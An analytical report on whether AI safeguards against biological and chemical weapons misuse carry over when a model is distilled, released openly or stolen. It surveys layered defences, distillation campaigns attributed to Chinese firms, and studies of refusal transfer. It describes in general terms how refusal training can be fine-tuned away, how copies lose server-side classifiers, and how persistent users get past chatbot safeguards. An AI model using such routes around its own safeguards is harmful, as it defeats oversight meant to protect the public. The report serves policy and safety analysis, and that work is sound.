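# Whether safeguards against biological and chemical misuse survive when a model's abilities are copied

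## Safeguards, and the ways a model's abilities are copied

Companies that build large AI models add safeguards to keep users from getting help with biological or chemical weapons, among other things. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Others run alongside the model on the company's computers. Another party can acquire much of what a model can do without acquiring all of these safeguards, either by training its own model on the original's answers or by obtaining the original's weights. Developers say that the copy then has the abilities but lacks the protections. Whether they are right depends on the safeguard and the method of copying.

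### Why biology and chemistry get special treatment

Developers worry more about what a general-purpose model learns about viruses than about what it learns about tax law, though it learns both from text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that every safety framework a leading AI company had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.) Anthropic gives two reasons for its own concern. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, which most weapons cannot do. The materials have also become easier to get, because made-to-order DNA costs less than it did and standard kits and laboratory equipment are widely on sale. Lack of know-how is therefore a larger part of what stands in an attacker's way, and a model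 can supply that know-how. Anthropic still considers an attack a low-probability, high-impact risk, and admits that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk.

The argument from contagion fits biology better than chemistry, since chemicals do not multiply. Developers still tend to treat the two together. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes one capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards) for both. A model reaches it if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating "biological or chemical threats". Much of the public material, including this document, is about biology and mentions chemistry only briefly.

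The field is hard to police because the dangerous knowledge and the useful knowledge are largely the same, a problem usually called dual use. OpenAI's examples are reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments. Each speeds up the search for drugs and vaccines but could also help someone with little training recreate a known threat. OpenAI adds that access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

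A developer cannot simply tell its model to avoid biology. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, OpenAI's executives were reluctant to have their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers. Anthropic's stricter settings reportedly got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during an outbreak. OpenAI described its compromise in 2025, saying that its model would give the general public high-level explanations of dual-use topics but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting.

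### The layers, and where each one sits

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. They hold what the model has learned and determine how it behaves (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Anyone who has the weights can run the model. When considering copying, the most useful thing to know about a safeguard is whether it is in the weights or somewhere else. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, makes this distinction by sorting safeguards into model-level, system-level and societal measures.

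A developer can start building safeguards into the weights by leaving detailed material on weapons out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to pass on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains why this filtering has limits. Removing all dual-use science would make the model much less useful for medicine and research, and a model can still develop a dangerous ability by combining pieces of knowledge that are harmless on their own. Someone can also get around the filter by supplying the missing knowledge later.

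Refusal training comes afterwards. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them, until it declines them by default. According to the Forum, safety training modifies "surface-level behaviors" but not the underlying capabilities, and further training can undo it.

The rest of the usual safeguards run on the developer's servers. Safety classifiers are separate systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's classifiers work in real time and target a narrow class of harmful information. OpenAI says that it runs similar monitors across every product that uses its most advanced models, and that a blocked answer also triggers an automated review and, where needed, a human one. Slower monitoring looks for patterns in what a user asks over time. As enforcement, OpenAI may suspend the account, investigate the person,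 and in egregious cases tell the police. Vetted access gives approved users abilities that are restricted for the public. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI promises "trusted-access pathways" to its advanced biological abilities for institutions with the right mission, expertise and safeguards, so that a vaccine laboratory, for example, need not face the same restrictions as the public.

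*Risky Business*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ends its list of the elements of OpenAI's arrangement with the ability to patch weaknesses quickly once somebody finds them. That ability, too, depends on control of the server, not on the weights, because a developer can repair the model it hosts but not a copy on someone else's machine.

A test of one recent model shows how hard it can be to tell from outside which layer of safeguards is blocking harmful requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. It received several variants of the same underlying model: one with the biological classifiers switched off, one with no biological safeguards, and some with all safeguards on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant without classifiers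 rarely refused the requests on one benchmark of harmful questions, while the variants with full safeguards refused them throughout. Someone who tested only the full product would have seen a well-protected model, without learning that its weights contributed very little to the refusals on this benchmark. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task even with the classifiers off. This is one benchmark and one pre-release version, but it is direct evidence that the outer layer can block harmful biological requests that the model's weights alone would rarely refuse.

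Developers stack the layers because they expect each one to fail some of the time. Security engineers call this defence in depth, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* defines as having several controls, so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system. The Forum's taxonomy adds that the layers should have "uncorrelated failure modes", meaning that whatever defeats one should not also defeat the next.

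Some protections don't depend on any model, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order. Copying a model does not change how strong these protections are, and the Forum argues that they become especially important once other developers can train equally capable models without safeguards.

### Four kinds of copying

"Copying" a model's abilities can mean four different things. Two are forms of distillation, in which someone trains a new model, called the student, on the outputs of the original, called the teacher. In the other two, someone has the original model's weights.

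| Kind of copying | What the copier has | Choice of training data | Refusal training | Classifiers, monitoring, bans, vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer distils its own model | Outputs, and the teacher's inner workings if wanted | The developer chooses again | Passes on in part; the developer can repeat it | The developer can apply them to the student |
| Adversarial distillation | Outputs only | Travels only as gaps in what the teacher can teach | Passes on in part at most | Stay behind |
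| Altering an open-weight model | The weights | Travels | Travels, but further training can remove it | Stay behind |
| Theft of weights | The weights | Travels | Travels, but further training can remove it | Stay behind |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as a cheap way to move abilities from a large, expensive teacher model into a small student model with little loss of performance. Companies routinely distill their own models to get versions that run faster or fit on a phone. This need not weaken the safeguards, because the same company owns both models and can repeat refusal training on the student and place it behind the same classifiers.

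OpenAI's November 2026 release suggests how an owner can safeguard a smaller model, whether or not distillation produced it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Sol as the lighter companion of GPT-6.2 Astra and reports that both reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry. OpenAI states that it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both, according to the system card (the release's safety document) quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Distillation can also serve as a safeguard. The Forum's report on mitigations mentions distilling a narrow student that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for a weapon. It calls the method exploratory and says that nobody yet knows how well it keeps the missing abilities from being rebuilt.

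Adversarial distillation is distillation from a model without its owner's permission, usually through covert access. A February 2026 OpenAI memo, reported in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, said that distillation has legitimate uses but that customers may not use OpenAI's outputs to build imitations of its frontier models. Developers have since disclosed what they say are adversarial distillation campaigns. The copier works without access to the model's weights, collecting its answers and, where possible, its reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers often hide these traces from users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, explains that they can contain information the final answer leaves out. The web version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*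 says that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing power it can use for training.

A student trained on many refusals would presumably learn to refuse, since a refusal is an output like any other. But a student can learn only from what is in its training set, and a large collection of ordinary answers about science and programming contains few refusals. The Forum writes that students which acquire a teacher's coding abilities learn "little, if any" of its safety training, though it offers no measurements for this, and the sentence is about coding. If a copy does refuse, it may have learned to do so from its own developer's training and not from its teacher. The developer chose the data for the student's original training and may also have given it refusal training before or after the distillation.

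An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A downloaded copy includes the whole inner layer, with any gaps left by what the developer excluded from the training data, but none of the outer layer. Users can run the model without a classifier, and no company monitors their use or can close their accounts. Özcan and colleagues stress that such a release has "no undo button", since people can keep copying and sharing the file indefinitely. They also report that changing a released model's behaviour takes little money or effort. This is done by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. People mostly use it for harmless purposes, such as making a model better at legal documents. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through fine-tuning, and standard evaluations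 often missed the damage. A built-in protection's tamper resistance is how well it withstands such changes.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's own servers. The Forum warns that refusal training may be less robust in this case too, but the developer still holds the weights and can keep its classifiers and monitoring running around the altered model.

A thief who steals a model's weights gets what an open release would provide, the full model without the safeguards that the developer runs around it. But a developer that publishes its weights knows that the safeguards inside them will have to work alone, while one that keeps its weights private may rely on its classifiers. The early GPT-6.2 Astra variant in SecureBio's test suggests how weak the safeguards inside the weights can be in that case. Developers also make versions without safeguards for testing,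 and a thief who stole one of those would face no refusals. The defence against theft is ordinary security. OpenAI lists access controls, limits on what data can leave its systems and a programme against insider threats. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI added stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for GPT-6 Astra because of that model's hacking abilities. These measures give no further protection once somebody has the weights in usable form.

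One kind of copying can also follow another. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. If the developer of such a model had distilled it from a closed American one, the student would lack the teacher's classifiers, and once its weights were released, anyone could remove whatever refusals it had.

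### Three things "degrade" can mean

People who say that safeguards "degrade" in copying may have any of three things in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

Some safeguards are not copied with the model. Classifiers, monitoring, bans and vetted access are services that a company runs, so a copy on another party's machine does not include them. No experiment is needed to show this, because it follows from where the safeguards run. The new owner may build its own classifiers, and the protection they give depends on how well it builds them.

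A disposition may transfer only partly. In distillation, the student may refuse dangerous requests as often as the teacher, half as often, or hardly ever. Finding out which requires giving both models such requests and counting their refusals. The student also needs to be tested before distillation, because otherwise refusals it would already have made could be attributed to the teacher.

A protection may also be copied intact but be easy to remove. An open-weight model can refuse every dangerous request at release but comply with all of them once someone has modified it. The useful measure is therefore how much skill, time and money it takes to remove the protection, which the released model's refusal rate doesn't show.

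It can therefore be clear that a copy has lost the outer layers of safeguards but uncertain whether it has lost the refusals. Much of the disagreement over copied models comes from treating the two claims as equally certain.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much each loss matters. Suppose that users send a model 1,000 harmful requests and its refusal training stops 900. The classifiers stop 95 of the remaining 100, so 5 get an answer. If refusals stop a share *r* of the requests and classifiers stop a share *c* of the remainder, the number that pass is 1,000 × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*), which here is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5.

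Suppose somebody distils the model into a student that refuses half as many requests as the teacher and has no classifier. The student refuses 450 of the 1,000 requests and the other 550 pass, 110 times as many as before.

If the copy had kept all its refusals and lost only the classifiers, 100 requests would pass, twenty times as many as at the start. If it had kept the classifiers and lost half its refusals, about 28 would pass, between five and six times as many. On these figures, more of the damage comes from losing the classifiers, which distillation cannot carry over, and that damage would occur even if the copy kept every refusal. The figures are invented, and others would give a different split. The example also leaves out how good the answers are, which depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student has picked up.

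The calculation also overstates the original model's safety, because it assumes the classifiers catch 95 per cent of the requests that got past the refusals. A developer may well know only the classifiers' success rate over all its test requests, which can be very different. Refusals and classifiers often come from similar language models trained on similar examples of harm, so there is a fair chance that the classifiers will miss a harmful request that the model failed to refuse. If the classifiers caught 95 per cent of harmful requests in general but only 60 of the 100 that got past the refusals, 40 would get through instead of 5.

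Repeated attempts make a safeguard more likely to fail. If 5 requests in 1,000 get through, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. Real users can do better because they learn from failed attempts. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, a short report on two of OpenAI's 2025 models, says that a monitor blocked 98.7 per cent of risky prompts in simulated tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the tests did not account for users who try again, and said that it relied partly on human monitoring to catch them. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that neither 99 per cent nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough. A year later, researchers at Cisco, the networking company, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude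 and Google's Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model is completely safe from a sufficiently persistent user.

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can limit a user's repeated attempts. If the company in the example closed an account after ten harmful requests, that user's chance of success would fall from 39 per cent to about 5. A banned user may open another account, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* asks businesses building on its models to guard against this. A user running the copy has no account for the company to close. At a success rate of 550 in 1,000, and again treating each try as independent, two tries would give that user a chance of about 80 per cent.

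## The argument that copied models lose their safeguards

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic says American developers build systems that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons, among other things. It argues that models made by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", so dangerous abilities can spread "with many protections stripped out entirely".

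The Frontier Model Forum's brief on adversarial distillation, published the same day, was more carefully worded. The Forum wrote that copiers may reproduce a model's core abilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. Read literally, this would be true even if most copies kept them. The Forum used its firmest wording for coding. On weapons, it said only that a student model can pick up scientific reasoning and that this "may have an impact" on fields relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

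OpenAI also made this argument on 20 November 2026, writing that a second model "can learn advanced frontier capabilities without inheriting the safeguards" of the first. On biology, it wrote only that if such abilities reached a model with weaker safeguards, that model "may" give help that the original would have refused or that the original's safeguards would have blocked. Anthropic had already become more definite in September. Its report on misuse of Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), said that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised company distils it.

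The Forum's statement is almost certainly true, because a student model never receives the teacher's classifiers. Anthropic's two statements are broader and need more evidence. Checking whether they hold for refusals requires testing actual copies, and Anthropic published no such tests with either statement.

### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The original model's protections do not carry over to the copy.
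2. The receiving developer does not restore them.
3. Dangerous scientific ability does carry over.
4. The copy then gives help that was not otherwise available.

The conclusion that copying raises the risk of a biological or chemical attack needs all four.

If the protections carried over, the copy would refuse what the original refuses, and copying would change little. Whether they carry over is an open question only for refusals. The loss also depends on how good the original's protections were, since a copy can't lose protection the original never had. In written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described American companies' efforts against misuse as having had "mixed success".

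The receiving developer might also build its own safeguards, in which case the risk would depend on how good they were. Developers who make the argument say little about this possibility, although Anthropic's evidence bears on it. In February it reported that DeepSeek, one of the three accused companies, had asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. If so, a company that distils a model can also train the copy to avoid certain subjects, at least when the company cares about those subjects.

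It is less clear how much Chinese developers care about weapons risks. Of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, had published safety test results, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by the Bulgarian news site Actualno in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). A company may test a model without publishing the results, or add safeguards without testing them. Actualno also reports that DeepSeek now says it may stop releasing the weights of its most capable models if it cannot document a margin of safety, and that chemical and biological risks are among those it considers. Whether this premise is true may therefore depend on the company and change from year to year.

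If copying did not transfer dangerous scientific ability, the copy would lack safeguards but would have little ability that needed them. A student model could become much better at programming without becoming more useful to someone who wants to poison people.

The last premise fails if the person asking could have got the same help from a textbook, an older open-weight model or the original model. Anthropic describes researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude for dual-use biology and whose work its biological classifier largely did not block. Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential, and much other dual-use research falls outside it. For that research, a copy of Claude without the classifier adds little to the help Claude already gives.

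An argument that needs four premises is weaker than any one of them. To use invented figures, if each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 41 per cent chance. But the premises need not hold for every copy. A single capable, unprotected model with public weights would be enough, and American developers have accused many companies of copying their models.

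### The disclosed campaigns

All four premises assume that somebody is copying the models, and most of the published evidence is about whether that is happening. In February Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax "with high confidence". It based the attribution on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

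Other developers made similar disclosures that month. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, mentions a case in which Google counted 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic said seven Chinese companies had run campaigns since its first disclosure and gave a count for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges, Anthropic, February 2026 | Exchanges, Anthropic, September 2026 | What the company was after |
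|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
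| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning traces, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding sessions and conversations |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding and tool use |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | Transcripts bought from resellers |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but the amount of traffic is a poor measure of how much any model learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

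A small collection of a model's answers can also be useful. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They built 10,750 examples from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, then trained one of Alibaba's models on them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract reasoning traces from its models that began in the first week of July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals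 associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether one actor was behind the rest.

The evidence in OpenAI's case is thinner than in Anthropic's. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI also did not say how many of the requests succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had ties to Moonshot (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, 2026). In November OpenAI said it had found several campaigns during the year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, 2026). It blamed some of the attempts on DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot (OKdiario, *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento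 interno de sus modelos*, 2026).

### What the US government has added

The White House took up the accusation in memorandum NSTM-4, written by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, and dated 23 April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) quotes him as writing that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. This goes further than the developers' claim that a copy fails to acquire safeguards, because Kratsios describes deliberate removal.

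Kratsios also seems to have had in mind protections other than those against biological and chemical misuse. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes him on guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which are unrelated to pathogens. He accepted that the copies do not match the full performance of the originals, so a copy could be good at what its maker wanted and poor at the science a weapon would need.

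A more detailed accusation followed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work on AI. In the executive summary, they describe this as a threat to American technological leadership but don't say whether the copies refuse dangerous requests.

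The advisory has weight because intelligence agencies may have information that companies cannot get. But some of its details are hard to reconcile with other facts. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. They also note that DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

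They also write that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's own September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu rather than Moonshot. The agencies may have had other sources, or Moonshot may have bought the data from someone else. The advisory is good evidence that large-scale copying happens, but weaker evidence for any particular claim about which model learned from which.

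### Were the copiers after biology?

One objection is that the accused companies wanted skills unrelated to biological or chemical weapons. In February Anthropic listed the targeted skills as reasoning, coding, tool use and similar abilities. The agencies' list for DeepSeek includes legal tasks, creative writing and coaching, and their list for Moonshot includes software engineering and mathematics. Neither list contains biology or chemistry. Companies that sell chatbots and programming assistants have good commercial reasons to want the listed skills, but no obvious one to want a model that helps with weapons.

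Anthropic answered this in September by arguing that general reasoning improves a model's performance on nearly every task, so a copy trained on another model's reasoning about code also gets better at other things. It said that in its own research, a distilled model could help people gain dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, even when the training exchanges contained little about biology.

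The answer is plausible, because a student model that reasons better can make more use of the biology it already knows. But it cannot learn new facts about viruses from programming exercises. Anthropic has not published the research, so outsiders cannot tell how much the student improved, or whether it improved at the difficult parts of weapons work or only at exam questions. OpenAI has published an experiment on what students learn from reasoning traces, but it was about hacking.

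One of Anthropic's cases suggests that safeguards on the model being copied can limit what a copier gets by asking directly. Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, whose hacking safeguards are stronger than those of earlier models, and eventually gave up. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because, Anthropic says, they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If biological classifiers work similarly, a copier would have trouble collecting dangerous biology directly, and the argument would depend even more on Anthropic's claim that ability spreads from other subjects.

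### The accusers' interests

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that the two companies pressed the US government to act and presented distillation as a threat to national security. Trump officials then threatened sanctions. The claim that copied models lose their safeguards greatly strengthens the two companies' case, because a government has more reason to punish the spread of help with bioweapons than a breach of a company's terms of use.

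Anthropic has a further interest because it wants American export controls on advanced chips, which it argues for openly in its February post. It says that people have wrongly taken the progress of Chinese models as proof that the controls do not work, when much of that progress came from American models. It adds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. On this account, distillation both undermines the controls and strengthens the case for them. A sceptic might ask what Chinese companies could have done that would have counted as evidence against the controls.

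The government's motives are also mixed. Kratsios issued his memorandum shortly before a trip to Beijing on which Trump was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios. Qian, an analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

The accusations may still be true. A company that is being copied is the one most likely to notice, and it would complain whether or not it also wanted export controls. There is also some evidence from people with less at stake. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024, although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. The Stack's *Stolen valor* (2026) describes work by eight researchers from seven institutions which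 suggests that Kimi and GLM models may have drawn on American models' hidden reasoning.

The Reuters investigation is probably the least partisan evidence. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they used OpenAI's models to train Chinese ones. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but not evidence of fraud, since much of it comes from published research.

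Reuters also heard conflicting accounts of how much distillation matters. A US official said the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If they are right, some of these companies would have reached the same level of ability without copying, but later. Preventing copying would then delay the risk but not remove it.

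Klaassen (2026) makes a different criticism in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*. On 1 September the US Department of Justice argued in court that fair use allows OpenAI to train on copyrighted text without a licence. A week later the three agencies described Chinese training on American models' outputs as malicious. Klaassen thinks these positions are inconsistent. She may well be right about ownership, but the safety argument does not depend on it, because a copy with the same abilities and no safeguards would be just as dangerous if the original developer had permitted it.

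### What the accused say

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. When reporters asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, he said it was "too early" to tell, according to Tom's Hardware. The dates give Moonshot some support against the suggestion in Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) that the July campaign against OpenAI may have helped to train K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the campaign peaked, and OpenAI describes the activity at the start of the month as low in volume. The dates are weaker evidence against Anthropic's charge, because the 23 million exchanges that it attributes to Moonshot began in May.

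China's commerce ministry, responding for the industry as a whole, rejected the agencies' allegations and said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", while the foreign ministry spoke of false accusations and smears (ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* (2026)). At least one example supports the countercharge. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Kimi model, among others, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

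Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific, an American official told Reuters. Alibaba, whose researchers had published a paper on training Qwen models with OpenAI's outputs, did not respond to Reuters' questions.

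These replies are about whether the companies copied other models and whether they were entitled to, not how much the resulting models would help someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon. Testers can find that out without knowing whether Kimi K3 was copied.

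## Whether the receiving models refuse dangerous requests

Since early 2025, researchers and government agencies have tested many Chinese models with dangerous requests. Few of the requests concerned biology or chemistry, and very few of the tests compared a model before and after distillation. There is therefore decent evidence of how readily the accused companies' models give harmful answers, but much less on whether copying is the reason.

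### Whether a student learns its teacher's refusals

Measuring how much a student has learned to refuse from its teacher requires three refusal rates on the same requests: the student's before distillation (*b*), the student's afterwards (*a*) and the teacher's (*t*). If the teacher refuses more than the student did at the start, the share of the gap that the student has closed is (*a* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*). In an invented example, a student whose refusal rate rose from 20 to 30 per cent under a teacher that refuses 90 per cent would have closed 10/70 of the gap, or about 14 per cent. A negative result would mean that the student refuses less often than it did before distillation, which can happen because training an existing model on another's answers is a form of fine-tuning.

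The figure is likely to be low when the copier wants programming skill, since ordinary answers about code contain few refusals. If the teacher declined one request in 1,000, a million answers would include only 1,000 refusals, and the copier has no use for them. When a separate classifier blocks an answer, the copier may get only an error message or nothing, so the student has no example of a refusal to learn from. A teacher that relies mainly on its classifiers, as the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant did on SecureBio's benchmark, also produces fewer refusals for the student to copy.

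A student model may still learn some caution if it is trained on enough of another model's answers about medicine or chemistry, since these often include warnings or leave out some details. It might learn more from reasoning traces, in which the original model sometimes considers whether to answer at all.

Students can learn to refuse when the distillation is designed for that purpose. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers steered a teacher model so strongly towards refusal that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then used it to train students from four different starting models. The students did not start refusing harmless instructions, and the researchers concluded that they had learned the teacher's safety behaviour without its excessive caution. This shows only that refusals can pass from one model to another, because a company covertly collecting answers about code,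 unlike these researchers, is not trying to transfer refusals and does not control the teacher.

In the same experiment, the researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. This search missed some refusals and wrongly counted other answers as refusals, so they also had another AI model judge the teacher's answers. Other studies count refusals differently, so refusal rates cannot be compared directly across studies.

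### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The best public test case comes from DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller models, which it had made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. The starting models are also public, so outsiders can compare each smaller model with the one it was trained from. DeepSeek owned R1, so this was not adversarial distillation, but the smaller models learned only from R1's outputs, as a covert copier's model would.

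*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared starting models with their distilled versions on two sets of Chinese-language safety questions. On the first, which asked the models to identify risky content, the starting models were right 76.17 per cent of the time and the distilled models did 2.17 per cent worse. On the second, which tested how they responded to risky questions, the starting models gave harmful answers 5.58 per cent of the time, and distillation reduced that rate somewhat. Both changes were small, so distillation seems neither to have made the safeguards collapse nor to have added strong new ones.

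The teacher is part of the reason. According to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 refused only 67.6 per cent of risky questions, about ten points fewer than the best model in the comparison, an older Qwen. On what appears to be the same measure, the six starting models averaged 60.65 per cent. So a student that learned R1's refusals perfectly would have gained only about seven points on average. The experiment is weak evidence about students whose teacher refuses almost everything dangerous, which is the case Anthropic and OpenAI have in mind.

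R1's results also show why a low refusal rate can mislead. R1 declined only about two thirds of the questions, but its rate of harmful answers was zero, so it apparently answered the rest harmlessly. A test that counts only refusals would miss this, even though the danger of an answer about weapons depends on whether it is vague or useful.

All of these figures are for general risks, such as discrimination, and for questions in Chinese. A model's trained behaviour can vary greatly between languages. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. Censorship is different from refusing to help with weapons, but refusal rates may vary as much between languages.

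A student's refusals may also be more fragile than its teacher's. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined when DeepSeek's distilled model based on Llama 8B settled on refusing or complying during its reasoning. On some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning determined the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead consistently to opposite outcomes. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the decision emerged more gradually over the whole reasoning trace.

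The researchers suggest that distillation may be one cause. A student that imitates reasoning traces may learn to reproduce deliberation without learning to base its answer on it. This is only a possibility, since the two models compared also differ in size, maker and training. However, the researchers found the same pattern in a student based on Qwen. Because the two students started from different models but shared a teacher, R1, the pattern more likely comes from R1's traces than from either starting model. If the explanation is right, a copy could match its teacher's refusal rate on an ordinary test and still be much easier to persuade to comply.

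### Traits that pass without visible examples

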